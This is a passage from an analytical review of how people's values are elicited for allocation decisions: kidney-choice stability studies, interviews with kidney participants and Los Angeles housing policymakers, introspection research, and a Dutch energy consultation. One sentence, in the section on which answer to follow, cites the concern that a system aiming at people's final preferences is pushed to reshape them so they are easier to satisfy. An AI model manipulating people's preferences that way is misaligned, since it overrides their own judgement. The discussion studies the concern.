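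Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning each description into a formula, and using the formulas to interpret later comparisons. They haven't tested this with people, and a word such as "fair" can have several reasonable formulas. Even with the right formulas, questions about single cases can't reveal the weight of a priority that cancels out completely. A linear model can include such a priority if analysts measure it across the whole policy and ask about whole policies. In the two-flat example, adding one attribute for how evenly the households share the flats makes the official's preferences exactly linear.

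## Experiments that ask people the same question again

Every method for handling inconsistent answers relies on an estimate of how much a person's answers vary. The most direct way to get one is to ask the same question more than once. For allocation decisions, the main evidence comes from two studies of kidney transplants by overlapping research teams.

### Ten sessions of the same comparisons

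Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 of these choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their features so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats. They ran two versions, one with four features per patient and one with five, and analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers. That left 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first version and 52 of the 82 for the second.

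A person's stability on a comparison was the share of the time they gave their more common answer, so someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 was 80 per cent stable. In the five-feature version, three of the repeated comparisons had an obvious answer, and average stability on these was at least 99 per cent. On the three comparisons that divided participants, it was 86 to 88 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six comparisons the same way every time.

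Haste does not seem to explain the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to alter it less than 2 per cent of the time. On divisive comparisons, they took longer when they gave an answer other than their usual one, in one case an average of 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1. The number of differences between the patients did not determine whether answers changed either, since the patients in one of the obvious comparisons differed on all five features.

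The best explanation for changes in a person's answers was how close the two patients were in value to that person. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's choices and calculated the gap between the patients' scores. On the divisive comparisons, this gap had a correlation of 0.43 with stability. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern, which is a problem for cutting-plane methods because they rely on close comparisons. Boerstler and colleagues add that some people may have been indifferent between the two patients, so their answers could vary without a change in their values.

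### The larger kidney study

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with many more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Only 132 completed all five. The sessions took about 22 minutes each and were about 45 hours apart on average.

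Each session again had 60 comparisons, now with eight features per patient: child dependents, years of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected weekly working hours, years on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, one patient was better on seven features and the other on one. In two others, each patient was better on two features and they were equal on the rest. In the two hardest, each patient was better on four. In one of these, the first patient had waited longer, could work more hours and had no convictions, while the second had more dependents, would gain more years of life and drank less.

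Response stability has the same meaning as in the earlier study:

response stability = times the person gave their usual answer / times the comparison appeared.

Each repeated comparison appears six times over three sessions. Someone who chooses patient A five times and patient B once has a response stability of 5/6, or 83 per cent, and departs from their usual answer 17 per cent of the time. Asking this person only twice would catch a change more often, one time in three, because 5 of the 15 possible pairs of their answers disagree. A person who tossed a coin every time would have an average stability of about 66 per cent, not 50 per cent, because whichever answer came up more often counts as the usual one.

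Model stability concerns all 60 answers in a session. The researchers fitted a separate logistic model, similar to Bradley–Terry, to each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose the two models agree on 85 per cent of the comparisons, and each picks the left-hand patient half the time. They would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so model stability is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Stability is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

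### How often answers changed

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. They were also less consistent when the patients' scores were close, when their own choices seemed to depend on many features, and when they answered slowly. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The link with close scores only weakly supports this, because random error would also change more answers when scores are close.

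People change their answers to other hard questions at similar rates. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* reports a trial of a health survey in which about 17 per cent of people changed their answer when asked again whether being dead was preferable to the worst state of health. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people changed about 29 per cent of their choices between gambles that they found almost equally attractive. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five in each of six dilemmas. After about a week, between 8 and 20 per cent had switched sides, depending on the dilemma. The averages and spread in Boerstler and colleagues' study imply that two answers from the same person to a divisive comparison differed about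 a fifth of the time, so people do not appear to change their choices about kidneys unusually often.

### Whether people's rules changed

Models fitted to the same person's answers in two sessions also agreed less the longer the gap between the sessions, but the correlation was only −0.12. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement reflects a change in the person, because two models fitted to 60 answers each will differ somewhat even if the person never changes.

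Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who followed a strict order of priorities without making mistakes. In the five-feature version, models from different sessions with the same person agreed on 89 per cent of comparisons for simulated people and 80 per cent for real people. Models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. The measuring tool could therefore account for more than half of real people's apparent disagreement with themselves. The remaining nine percentage points may not reflect a change of values either, since a person with fixed weights who sometimes makes mistakes would also produce less consistent models than a simulated person. Keswani and colleagues corrected for chance agreement but report no such baseline.

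They divided their participants at the median of each measure, which makes half of them "unstable" by definition.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features at first, and fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features at first, then fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout, with similar weights |
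| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features throughout, with changing weights |

The researchers measured how complicated a person's rule was by calculating the entropy of the features' shares of importance, which is zero if one feature has all the importance and about 2.08 if all eight have equal shares. Among people with stable answers, entropy fell from session to session, and they relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues regard this simplification as one mechanism of change. Another possible mechanism is that people with unstable answers but stable models may have kept applying the same complicated rule, which leaves many cases finely balanced. People who were unstable on both measures changed the weights of features a great deal. They also answered faster than those with unstable answers and stable models, which suggests that they deliberated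 less. They may have treated each case separately, or their answers may have contained more random variation.

Random variation alone could produce much of this pattern. When answers are noisy, a logistic model gives some importance to features that the person ignores, so an erratic person will seem to use many features and to change their weights between sessions. Someone who kept the same rule but made fewer mistakes with practice would seem to be simplifying it. The measure of changing weights is a running total of squared changes, so it can never fall, and its rise over time is not evidence of a growing change. However, it rose faster among people who were unstable on both measures, which does distinguish them from the others.

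Comparing how often answers change within a session and between sessions in the existing data could separate the two explanations better. The repeated questions appeared twice in each session, and people are less likely to change their values within 22 minutes than over several days. If the two rates are the same, most of the variation is probably noise. A higher rate between sessions would suggest that something more lasting had changed. Neither paper reports the two rates separately, but Keswani and colleagues have published their data.

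### Predicting unstable people

Keswani and colleagues trained several programs to predict people's choices. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors in every group.

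A program can have a higher error rate because a person answers the same question inconsistently, even if it has represented their values correctly. If a person gives their usual answer to a question 80 per cent of the time, even a perfect account of their values will predict the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. Inconsistent answers also make the weights harder to learn, and the error rate alone can't show how much each effect contributes.

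For three of the four training sessions, predictions for people who were unstable on both measures got worse as time passed after training. However, these people were already harder to predict at the start than people who were stable on both. For networks trained on the first session, the fitted error began at about 24 per cent for the unstable group and 14 per cent for the stable group, and rose slowly for each. Retraining on recent answers would therefore remove only a small part of the difference between the groups.

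### Participants and dropouts

The patients were hypothetical, and the participants were members of the public paid by the hour. The studies can't show whether a transplant official would give steadier answers because of experience and responsibility, or hesitate more because a real person would not get the kidney. Most of the comparisons also combined features at random, so participants had to judge some patients unlike any seen in practice.

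More than two-thirds of the participants in the larger study are missing from the analysis. If careless people were more likely to drop out or fail the attention checks, the results understate how much answers vary in an ordinary survey. The number of sessions may also affect who counts as unstable. The published formula adds up the model stability of each pair of consecutive sessions, which gives four terms for a person with five sessions but only two for a person with three. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who left early would tend to get lower totals. The study also lasted less than two weeks for most participants, so it provides little evidence about how values change over a career.

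These weaknesses matter more for the explanations of why people changed their answers than for the rate of change, which can be calculated without a model. An official who answers a close comparison once may well answer differently the next time, and a system's error budget should allow for that.

### Which answer to follow

Suppose the housing official's answers in January imply weights of 0.60 for total benefit, 0.30 for equality and 0.10 for need. In February, the official's answers to the same questions imply weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Policy A is best under the January weights, but policy B is best under the February weights. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those from tiredness or inattention, but they acknowledge that one can rarely distinguish the two from choices alone.

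The distinction can be finer than that. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of chatbot replies, which developers use to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 44 cases, the same person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. The researchers attributed 25 of these to people who had no real opinion, such as one who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. They attributed 14 to preferences that people had constructed while answering, four to confusion about the task, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. The proportions depend on how the researchers read each exchange, but the categories call for different remedies. Asking again won't help an official who has no view about obesity, but one torn between equality and need may benefit from seeing what each policy would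 do.

The case for following the earlier answer is strongest when a person has deliberately made a commitment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. An official might likewise set priorities before learning which applicants would benefit, to resist later pressure. Earlier answers are also safe from any influence the system has later, which is a concern given the evidence in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). But a system that always follows earlier answers holds the person to views they may have good reason to abandon.

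Later answers can draw on more experience and facts. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people who came to rely on fewer features may have been working out what mattered most to them. Tiredness could also lead people to use fewer features. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging outcomes partly from the person's later standpoint, because people can come to regret choices that satisfied them at the time. But the latest answer may be no more settled than the one before. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants to judge the same dilemmas a third time, those who had changed sides between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change again. People who said they had changed their minds after thought or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Carroll and colleagues also warn that a system that aims to satisfy people's final preferences has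 an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

A considered judgement is one that a person stands by after seeing the relevant facts, their own conflicting answers and what would follow from each answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people gave more stable answers after reflecting on trade-offs. General principles may also last longer than answers to close cases. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI model should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that it still represented their preferences. However, agreeing with one's own words is easy, and the statements did not require anyone to choose between two patients.

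It is hard to decide how much reflection is enough and who should choose the facts and arguments that the person sees. Carroll and colleagues note that treating one set of preferences as the correct one always requires a value judgement. Pointing out a contradiction may also push someone into consistent answers that don't reflect their views. Even so, considered judgement is the most suitable aim for allocation policies, because a policy may last for years and officials usually have time to think. The January and February answers are then both evidence about what the official would conclude after reflection, and neither takes priority because of its date.

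An analyst could show the official both answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. If the official can't decide, the system can keep both sets of weights and look for a policy that does well under each. Policies A and B each lose about 0.07 under the weights that favour the other. Policy C scores within 0.01 of the best under both the January and the February weights, so the official could adopt it without deciding which month's answers were right.

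## Interviews about how allocation decisions are made

Repeating a question shows how often someone's answer changes, but not the rule behind the answer. Two groups of researchers asked people to explain how they would allocate scarce resources. One interviewed members of the public about kidney patients, and the other interviewed policymakers in Los Angeles about matching homeless people to housing.

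### Choosing between kidney patients

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans online, recruited through a website that pays research participants. They asked each participant to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys and was not bound by existing ones.

Participants first said which facts about a patient should count. They then thought aloud while comparing three pairs of patients. The researchers built the first pair during the interview from two factors the participant had just called relevant, with each patient better on one of them. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, where people had often changed their answers to them. These pairs divided participants here too, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

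Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the whole team then developed the codes into themes. This method, reflexive thematic analysis, relies on the researchers' interpretation instead of a fixed list of categories.

Almost all participants mentioned age early on, usually because younger patients would benefit for longer. Most also considered waiting time important, and many took dependents into account. Participants disagreed about criminal records, obesity, and past drinking or smoking. Most rejected working hours as a factor, and almost all ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without being asked.

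Participants could care about the same factor for different reasons. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, others as a measure of suffering on dialysis, and others as a place in a queue that should be respected out of fairness. Past drinking mattered to some because it might predict how well a patient would look after the kidney, and to others because they thought patients should answer for their choices. Two people could therefore give waiting time or drinking the same weight and still disagree about a patient who had waited for years in stable health, or one who had stopped drinking.

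Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise did not count each unit of a factor equally. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Four counted waiting time mainly when it was between 5 and 10 years. The interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, so this threshold probably came from the briefing rather than from a view they already held.

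When the choice was hard, eight participants decided by a single prominent factor, often after dismissing other factors as irrelevant or too similar between patients. Four gave each patient points. One counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, then added that dependents and life years should count for more. When participants later rated five descriptions of decision-making, most chose the one about giving each factor a weight, but they could say only which weights were larger, not what the weights were.

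Six participants expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Four changed their view of whether a factor was relevant while explaining it. One had ruled out working hours but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant.

The interviewers also asked whether AI could help medical professionals with these decisions. They didn't show participants a model of their own judgement, so the answers are about AI in general. Thirteen participants thought it could be useful, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process". Others hoped AI would be more objective than they were, because they suspected they were biased, for example by valuing dependents more highly because they were parents themselves. A system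 that learned from these participants' choices would reproduce any such bias.

### Comparing the explanations with a weighted sum

Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models can't capture how people make these decisions. But some of the reasoning fits a linear model easily, and some would fit if the attributes were changed.

| Reported reasoning | Can a weighted sum express it? |
|---|---|
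| Working hours are irrelevant | Yes, with a weight of zero |
| Life years matter more than dependents | Yes, with a larger weight for life years over the stated ranges |
| Having dependents matters, but not how many | Yes, if the attribute is "any dependents" instead of their number |
| Waiting time matters only between 5 and 10 years | Only if a curved score replaces the number of years |
| Dependents matter only when the patient is young | Only if one attribute combines the two facts |
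| The patient with more advantages should win | Only in special cases, such as when every factor has two levels |
| The top factor decides unless the patients are close on it | Not in general |
| A factor becomes relevant during the discussion | Not with one fixed set of weights |

A rule that makes dependents matter only for young patients breaks the independence condition behind weighted sums. Rules based on closeness cause a deeper problem. One participant put life years first and considered dependents only if the patients were close on life years. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and consider three patients:

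- Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents.
- Patient B would gain 14 years and has one dependent.
- Patient C would gain 18 years and has no dependents.

The rule ranks A above B and B above C because of dependents, but C above A because of life years. A weighted sum can't reproduce this cycle, which comes from a deliberate rule rather than random error. The participant might still abandon the rule after seeing the cycle.

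Other statements are less of a problem for linear models than they first appear. One participant reported placing more weight on waiting time in the third comparison because the patients were more alike in other respects. Keswani and colleagues treat this as a change in the factor's importance, but the participant may have used "weight" to mean influence on this particular choice. Even with fixed weights, waiting time has more influence on the result when the other differences are smaller.

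Several of the same researchers tested whether a model closer to the reasoning people described in the interviews would predict choices better. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage model. It first learns how a person converts each factor into a score, which may involve a threshold, a curve, or a rule that depends on another factor. It then adds up the scores and compares the patients.

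The model was fitted separately to 15 and 40 people from the two versions of Boerstler and colleagues' study. In both versions, it correctly predicted 90 per cent of the choices held back from training. A logistic model with linear weights predicted 90 and 89 per cent. A standard additive model with flexible curves did worse, at 87 and 84 per cent, perhaps because it fitted noise in the answers.

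The two-stage model revealed rules that the linear weights missed. For one person, the first dependent counted much more than the second, and life years mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Yet the two-stage model predicted this person's choices only slightly better than the linear model, at 78 per cent compared with 76. A weighted sum can therefore predict people's choices well even when they don't reason that way, at least on the kinds of cases researchers usually test. Its errors may be concentrated in unusual cases, such as a choice between a patient with one dependent and a patient with five.

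### Matching people to housing in Los Angeles

For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 policymakers who advise the Los Angeles homeless services authority or represent leading service providers. Four had worked as case workers or matchers, the staff who pair people with housing, and two had been homeless. By then, the city had stopped using the vulnerability score to rank people for housing, partly because of evidence of racial bias, and used it only to help decide who was eligible.

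Each interview lasted 60 to 75 minutes. The interviewer asked about the existing system, then presented an AI policy that two members of the team had helped to develop. The policy assigns each person to one of three queues: services only, short-term rental assistance or long-term supportive housing. It is designed to maximise the number of people who leave homelessness. Within each queue, people receive help in order of arrival. An AI researcher and a social work researcher separately coded some of the transcripts and resolved their differences over three rounds. The AI researcher then coded the rest.

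The policymakers wanted a tool that would reduce tedious work for overstretched staff, speed up matching and limit human bias, while keeping people involved in decisions. Four suggested software to identify which housing a client was eligible for, and one wanted it to warn case workers about missing forms. These tools would need accurate records but no model of anyone's values.

By the end of the interviews, 12 of the 13 policymakers saw at least some potential benefit in using AI for matching. One remained opposed because they thought a computer would sever a human connection. This is fairly weak evidence of support for it, since the interviewer was an expert in AI and showed participants estimates of how the policy would improve results. The policymakers also didn't choose between outcomes, so their comments show which considerations mattered to them but not how much.

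Many of those considerations were missing from the policy's data. Clients can refuse an offer, and some need temporary accommodation before they are ready for a permanent home. A shared shelter may be traumatic for someone who has spent years in jail. Some older supportive housing units are in areas with fewer services, but the AI policy treated all units of one type as equivalent, as did the simulated housing policies in Vayanos and colleagues' study. Analysts could add attributes for unit quality and client preference, but they would first have to collect the information.

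Other considerations are constraints, which no weight should override. Funders reserve some units for veterans, people with HIV or particular age groups, and undocumented people can't receive long-term supportive housing. Each of the city's eight service areas has its own limited stock, and some build no housing. A system should exclude ineligible matches before it compares the rest. If it treated eligibility as another attribute to weigh, high enough scores on other attributes could lead it to recommend an impossible match.

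One policymaker said that when a politician called about a particular client, staff had to act whatever the client's score. A system that learned weights from past placements could wrongly count these interventions as the staff's own priorities, so political pressure needs different treatment. Several policymakers also distrusted the data, and some suspected that clients or case workers exaggerated answers to the vulnerability questionnaire to improve the chance of getting housing.

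### Disagreements over fairness and waiting times

The policymakers disagreed about which of two measures of racial fairness the system should use. Allocation parity means that racial groups receive housing at equal rates, and outcome parity means that they leave homelessness at equal rates. A system usually cannot achieve both. One policymaker felt more comfortable with allocation parity because predictions of outcomes might reproduce historical bias. Another objected that not everyone needs supportive housing, so equal rates could be the wrong aim.

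This dispute is partly about facts and measurement. Someone might care most about equal outcomes but choose allocation parity because they don't trust the predictions. A pairwise comparison would record only the choice, and a system might infer that the person valued equal access more than equal outcomes. If the predictions improved, the system would keep following a preference the person no longer had.

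They also disagreed about whether clients should know their place in the queue and their expected wait. One would have loved to provide this information but couldn't see how the current system could do it. Others feared that a wrong estimate would destroy trust, that a ten-year wait would discourage people from seeking help, or that someone near the front might stop attending appointments. These concerns are about how the authority communicates its decisions, so a model that scores only who gets housing would leave them out.

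### Whether people know how they decide

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the classic objection to evidence from interviews. They argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and instead report causes that seem plausible. In one experiment they review, people changed their opinion after writing an essay against it, then said they had held the new opinion all along.

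People can defend answers they never gave. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate moral statements, then secretly reversed two of the statements and asked participants to explain their ratings. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

Some participants may have noticed the switch and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues found in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) that people's pupils widened when they saw a picture they hadn't chosen, whether or not they mentioned the switch. Their experiments used photographs and faces, not moral views. Even if the same explanation holds for moral views, it only partly answers the objection, because an interviewer can't rely on reasons that people give to avoid an awkward correction.

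The kidney interviews contain a possible example. The participant who reported giving waiting time more weight explained that the patients' life expectancies were closer in the third comparison than in the second. This explanation sounds reasonable, but other participants' descriptions of the same patients indicate that the gap was larger in the third comparison, at about 10 years compared with 5 in the second.

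Recent evidence on how well people know the weights they give to different attributes is more encouraging. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films and then report how they had decided. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and those inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices estimated the weights less accurately, which suggests that people weren't simply inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

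People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35 to 47 per cent identified the method that best fitted their choices, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that the kidney participants' accounts of which factors mattered are more reliable than their accounts of the rules they followed. But the participants in Morris and colleagues' studies knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and choosing a home differs greatly from deciding who gets a kidney.

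Self-knowledge may also vary by topic. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), a study of school choice, people's ratings of each attribute's importance had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the weights inferred from their choices. Using their stated weights would have changed about 16 per cent of the choices. This correlation is not directly comparable with the one Morris and colleagues found, because the school study compared different people on each attribute, whereas Morris and colleagues compared the attributes within each person.

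The timing and form of a question also affect the answer. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report what they are thinking about during a task, but often have to infer an answer when asked later to describe their method in general. Keswani and colleagues likewise learned more from what participants said during the comparisons than from their later ratings of decision strategies. Some of what participants said while thinking aloud may still be unreliable, because the interviewers also asked for reasons, which can prompt people to invent them.

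The objection is weak against much of what the policymakers said. They said that units differ, funders impose conditions and politicians intervene. These are claims about the housing system, and researchers can check them against records or with other staff. The kidney interviews also show which considerations a questionnaire should cover, though not how common each one is among the public.

An analyst can test a participant's explanation of their own reasoning. If a participant says that it matters whether a patient has dependents but not how many, the analyst can ask them to choose between two otherwise identical patients, one with one dependent and the other with four. If the participant consistently chooses the patient with four, the stated rule doesn't describe their choices. They may still endorse the rule, just as the participant who ruled out working hours might still do so after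 noticing that working hours had influenced their choice. The analyst would then have to ask whether the system should follow the rule or the choices.

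## Survey data that pair choices with written reasons

When a respondent's written reasons don't match their choices, an interviewer can ask about it on the spot, but a program that handles hundreds of survey responses needs a rule for which to rely on. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) compares several such rules using a Dutch public consultation about energy policy. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to choose which respondents to question further.

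### The energy survey

In April and May 2020, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents what they found important for future decisions on energy policy. Each of the 1,376 participants had 100 points to divide among six policies, which the organisers had developed with 45 residents. Participants could then write a reason for each policy they had given points to, and 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 reasons.

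Four annotators marked the words in these reasons that expressed a value and agreed on a list of 18 values. To keep the analysis manageable, the researchers used only five, each with at least 250 labels: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. Leadership here means that someone, often the municipality, takes charge and provides clarity. Self-determination means that residents can make and carry out their own decisions about renewable energy.

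The cut-off removed the values closest to the usual concerns in allocation. The annotators had labelled the fair distribution of benefits and burdens 185 times and equality 113 times. A resident who cared most about fairness would still have received a ranking of the five remaining values, with no sign that fairness had been left out.

### From points to a ranking

To infer values from points, a system needs data on which policies serve which values. The researchers linked a value to a policy if it appeared in at least 20 of the reasons residents gave for the policy. The resulting table is a very simple grounding, in which a policy either serves a value (1) or doesn't (0). The table starts out the same for every resident. The second row shows how one resident in the researchers' worked example divided the points.

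| | Municipality takes the lead | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | Large-scale generation in a few places | Energy storage | Major energy supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
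| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The choices-only method scores each value by adding up the points of all the policies linked to it. Nature and landscape, for example, scores 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70. Cost-effectiveness scores highest, followed by cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, and self-determination.

The table linking values to policies limits how much a resident's choices can affect this ranking. Cost-effectiveness is linked to all six policies, so no other value can outrank it. Every policy linked to leadership is also linked to cooperation, so leadership can't outrank cooperation. Self-determination can't outrank nature and landscape for the same reason. Five values have 120 possible orders without ties, but this table can produce only five of them, however a resident divides the points.

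### Using the reasons

The reasons-only method ignores the points and counts how many of a person's reasons mention each value. A reason for a policy with 5 points therefore counts as much as a reason for one with 80. Suppose the resident in the table wrote two reasons, one for large-scale generation and one for becoming a major energy supplier, and both mentioned only nature and landscape. That value would rank first, and the other four would tie for second.

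A more cautious method starts from the choices-only ranking and uses reasons only to break ties. In another of the researchers' examples, a resident divides the points as 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, which gives leadership and cooperation 80 each. If the resident mentions cooperation but not leadership in their reasons, cooperation ranks above leadership. This tie is common because it occurs whenever someone gives no points to the last policy.

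The other two methods assume that a conflict between points and reasons, or between one reason and another, comes from a mistake in the table. They correct the table for that person and recalculate the scores.

In the first method, reasons take precedence over choices. If a person explains a policy by one value, and the choices-only ranking places a value they never mention above it, the method removes the link between the unmentioned value and that policy. For the resident who wrote twice about nature and landscape, it removes the links between cost-effectiveness and both policies, and between cooperation and the last one. Cost-effectiveness falls from 100 points to 60 and cooperation from 80 to 60, so both tie with leadership. Nature and landscape keeps its 70 points and rises from third place to first. The algorithm as printed does not check whether the person mentioned the higher-ranked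 value elsewhere, so it could also remove links that the person had confirmed.

This method never adds a link to the table. Suppose a resident gives all 100 points to energy storage and gives cooperation as the reason, but the table does not link cooperation to storage. The method removes the three values that the table links to storage, which leaves all five values with a score of zero. Breaking ties afterwards puts cooperation first, so this method works better with tie-breaking than alone.

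The remaining method compares a person's reasons with each other. Suppose someone gives leadership as the reason for choosing the first policy and self-determination as the reason for choosing the second, although the table links both policies to both values. The first reason suggests that leadership matters more, and the second suggests the opposite. The method assumes that each value was relevant only to the policy it was used to explain, and removes the other two links. For the resident in the table, this would reduce leadership from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, without changing their ranking. The method also barely changed the rankings across all residents.

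The researchers also applied in sequence the three methods that combine points and reasons, resolving conflicts between reasons first, then conflicts between reasons and choices, and finally ties.

### Valuing and deliberating

To justify letting a person's words override their points, the researchers draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he distinguishes valuing something from merely believing that it is valuable. A person who values something is also prone to certain emotions about it, feels that those emotions are deserved, and tends to treat facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

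Siebert and colleagues write that "valuing is deliberatively consequential", meaning that people treat what they value as relevant to what they should do. They infer that if a choice rests on deliberation about values, those values will appear in the person's explanation of the choice. In their example, Alice values online privacy but may still share a photo of herself speaking at a conference because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. But if she never treats privacy as relevant to what she should do, she probably doesn't value it.

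The example supports a weaker conclusion than the methods need. In the 3:AM interview *death afterlife justice and value*, Scheffler calls the reasons involved "pro tanto", meaning that they count in favour of an action but other reasons can outweigh them. His account therefore implies that someone who values the landscape will give it some weight in relevant decisions, but it doesn't specify how much. Nor does it support ranking a value mentioned twice above one mentioned once.

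When people don't mention a consideration, the methods also take that as evidence that it was irrelevant to them. Scheffler's claim is about what people consider, not what they write, so this inference requires a further assumption about how people write explanations. A resident may leave out cost because it seems too obvious to mention, or because one sentence about the landscape seemed enough.

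### Reasons written after the choice

The written reasons may also be rationalizations, produced to make a choice look sensible when something else motivated it. The survey's design made this possible because residents divided their points first and explained them afterwards. If a resident supported a policy out of habit or self-interest and then wrote about the landscape, a method that trusts reasons over choices would move the ranking further from the resident's actual motive. The experiments in which people defended moral ratings they had never given show how easily people produce such explanations.

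The written reasons in the survey may not always show why people chose a policy. Leadership accounts for 349 of the 604 value labels on reasons for the policy under which the municipality takes the lead. Self-determination accounts for 305 of the 590 labels on reasons for the policy under which residents do it themselves. Many people may have chosen these policies because of those values, but a person with no particular reason could write much the same thing by paraphrasing the policy's name.

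Liscio and colleagues acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral choices come from intuition rather than deliberation. They reply that they are interested in valuing as a deliberative process that can support public participation and make its results more legitimate, and are not trying to model how individuals make moral decisions.

This is a reasonable answer for a public consultation. A council has to justify its policy to residents, and the reasons residents are willing to give in public are relevant to that justification regardless of what caused their choices. The answer is less convincing for a system that is supposed to follow one official's values, because the system will apply the estimated ranking to decisions the official hasn't yet considered, and a rationalization that fits one choice may be a poor guide to the next. Still, this objection is not a reason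 to go back to points alone, since the points produced a ranking that mostly reflected the table.

### The human evaluation

To test the methods, the researchers asked two people familiar with values research and with this consultation to judge residents' priorities. The evaluators saw a resident's points and written reasons, but not the methods' rankings. They judged pairs of values on which the methods disagreed, saying which value mattered more to the resident, that the two mattered equally, or that they didn't know.

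The evaluators made 1,047 judgements and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them (27 per cent), so even a person who had read everything the resident wrote often couldn't rank two values. Among the remaining judgements, both evaluators gave an answer for 269 comparisons and agreed on 122 (45 per cent). The kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.247, where 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that they would have agreed on about 27 per cent by chance alone.

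On the 122 comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the choices-only method. Siebert and colleagues reported 3.31 in the original paper, which had one extra link in the table and combined the methods slightly differently. Using reasons alone did almost as well as the combined method, and giving reasons precedence over choices also did well. Resolving conflicts between reasons did slightly worse than using choices alone.

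The ratio reflects the weakness of the choices-only method as much as the strength of the others. No method can match more than 100 per cent of the judgements, so the ratio implies that choices alone matched at most 38 per cent, while guessing at random among three answers would match about 33. The evaluators also saw no pairs on which all the methods agreed, which enlarged the differences between methods.

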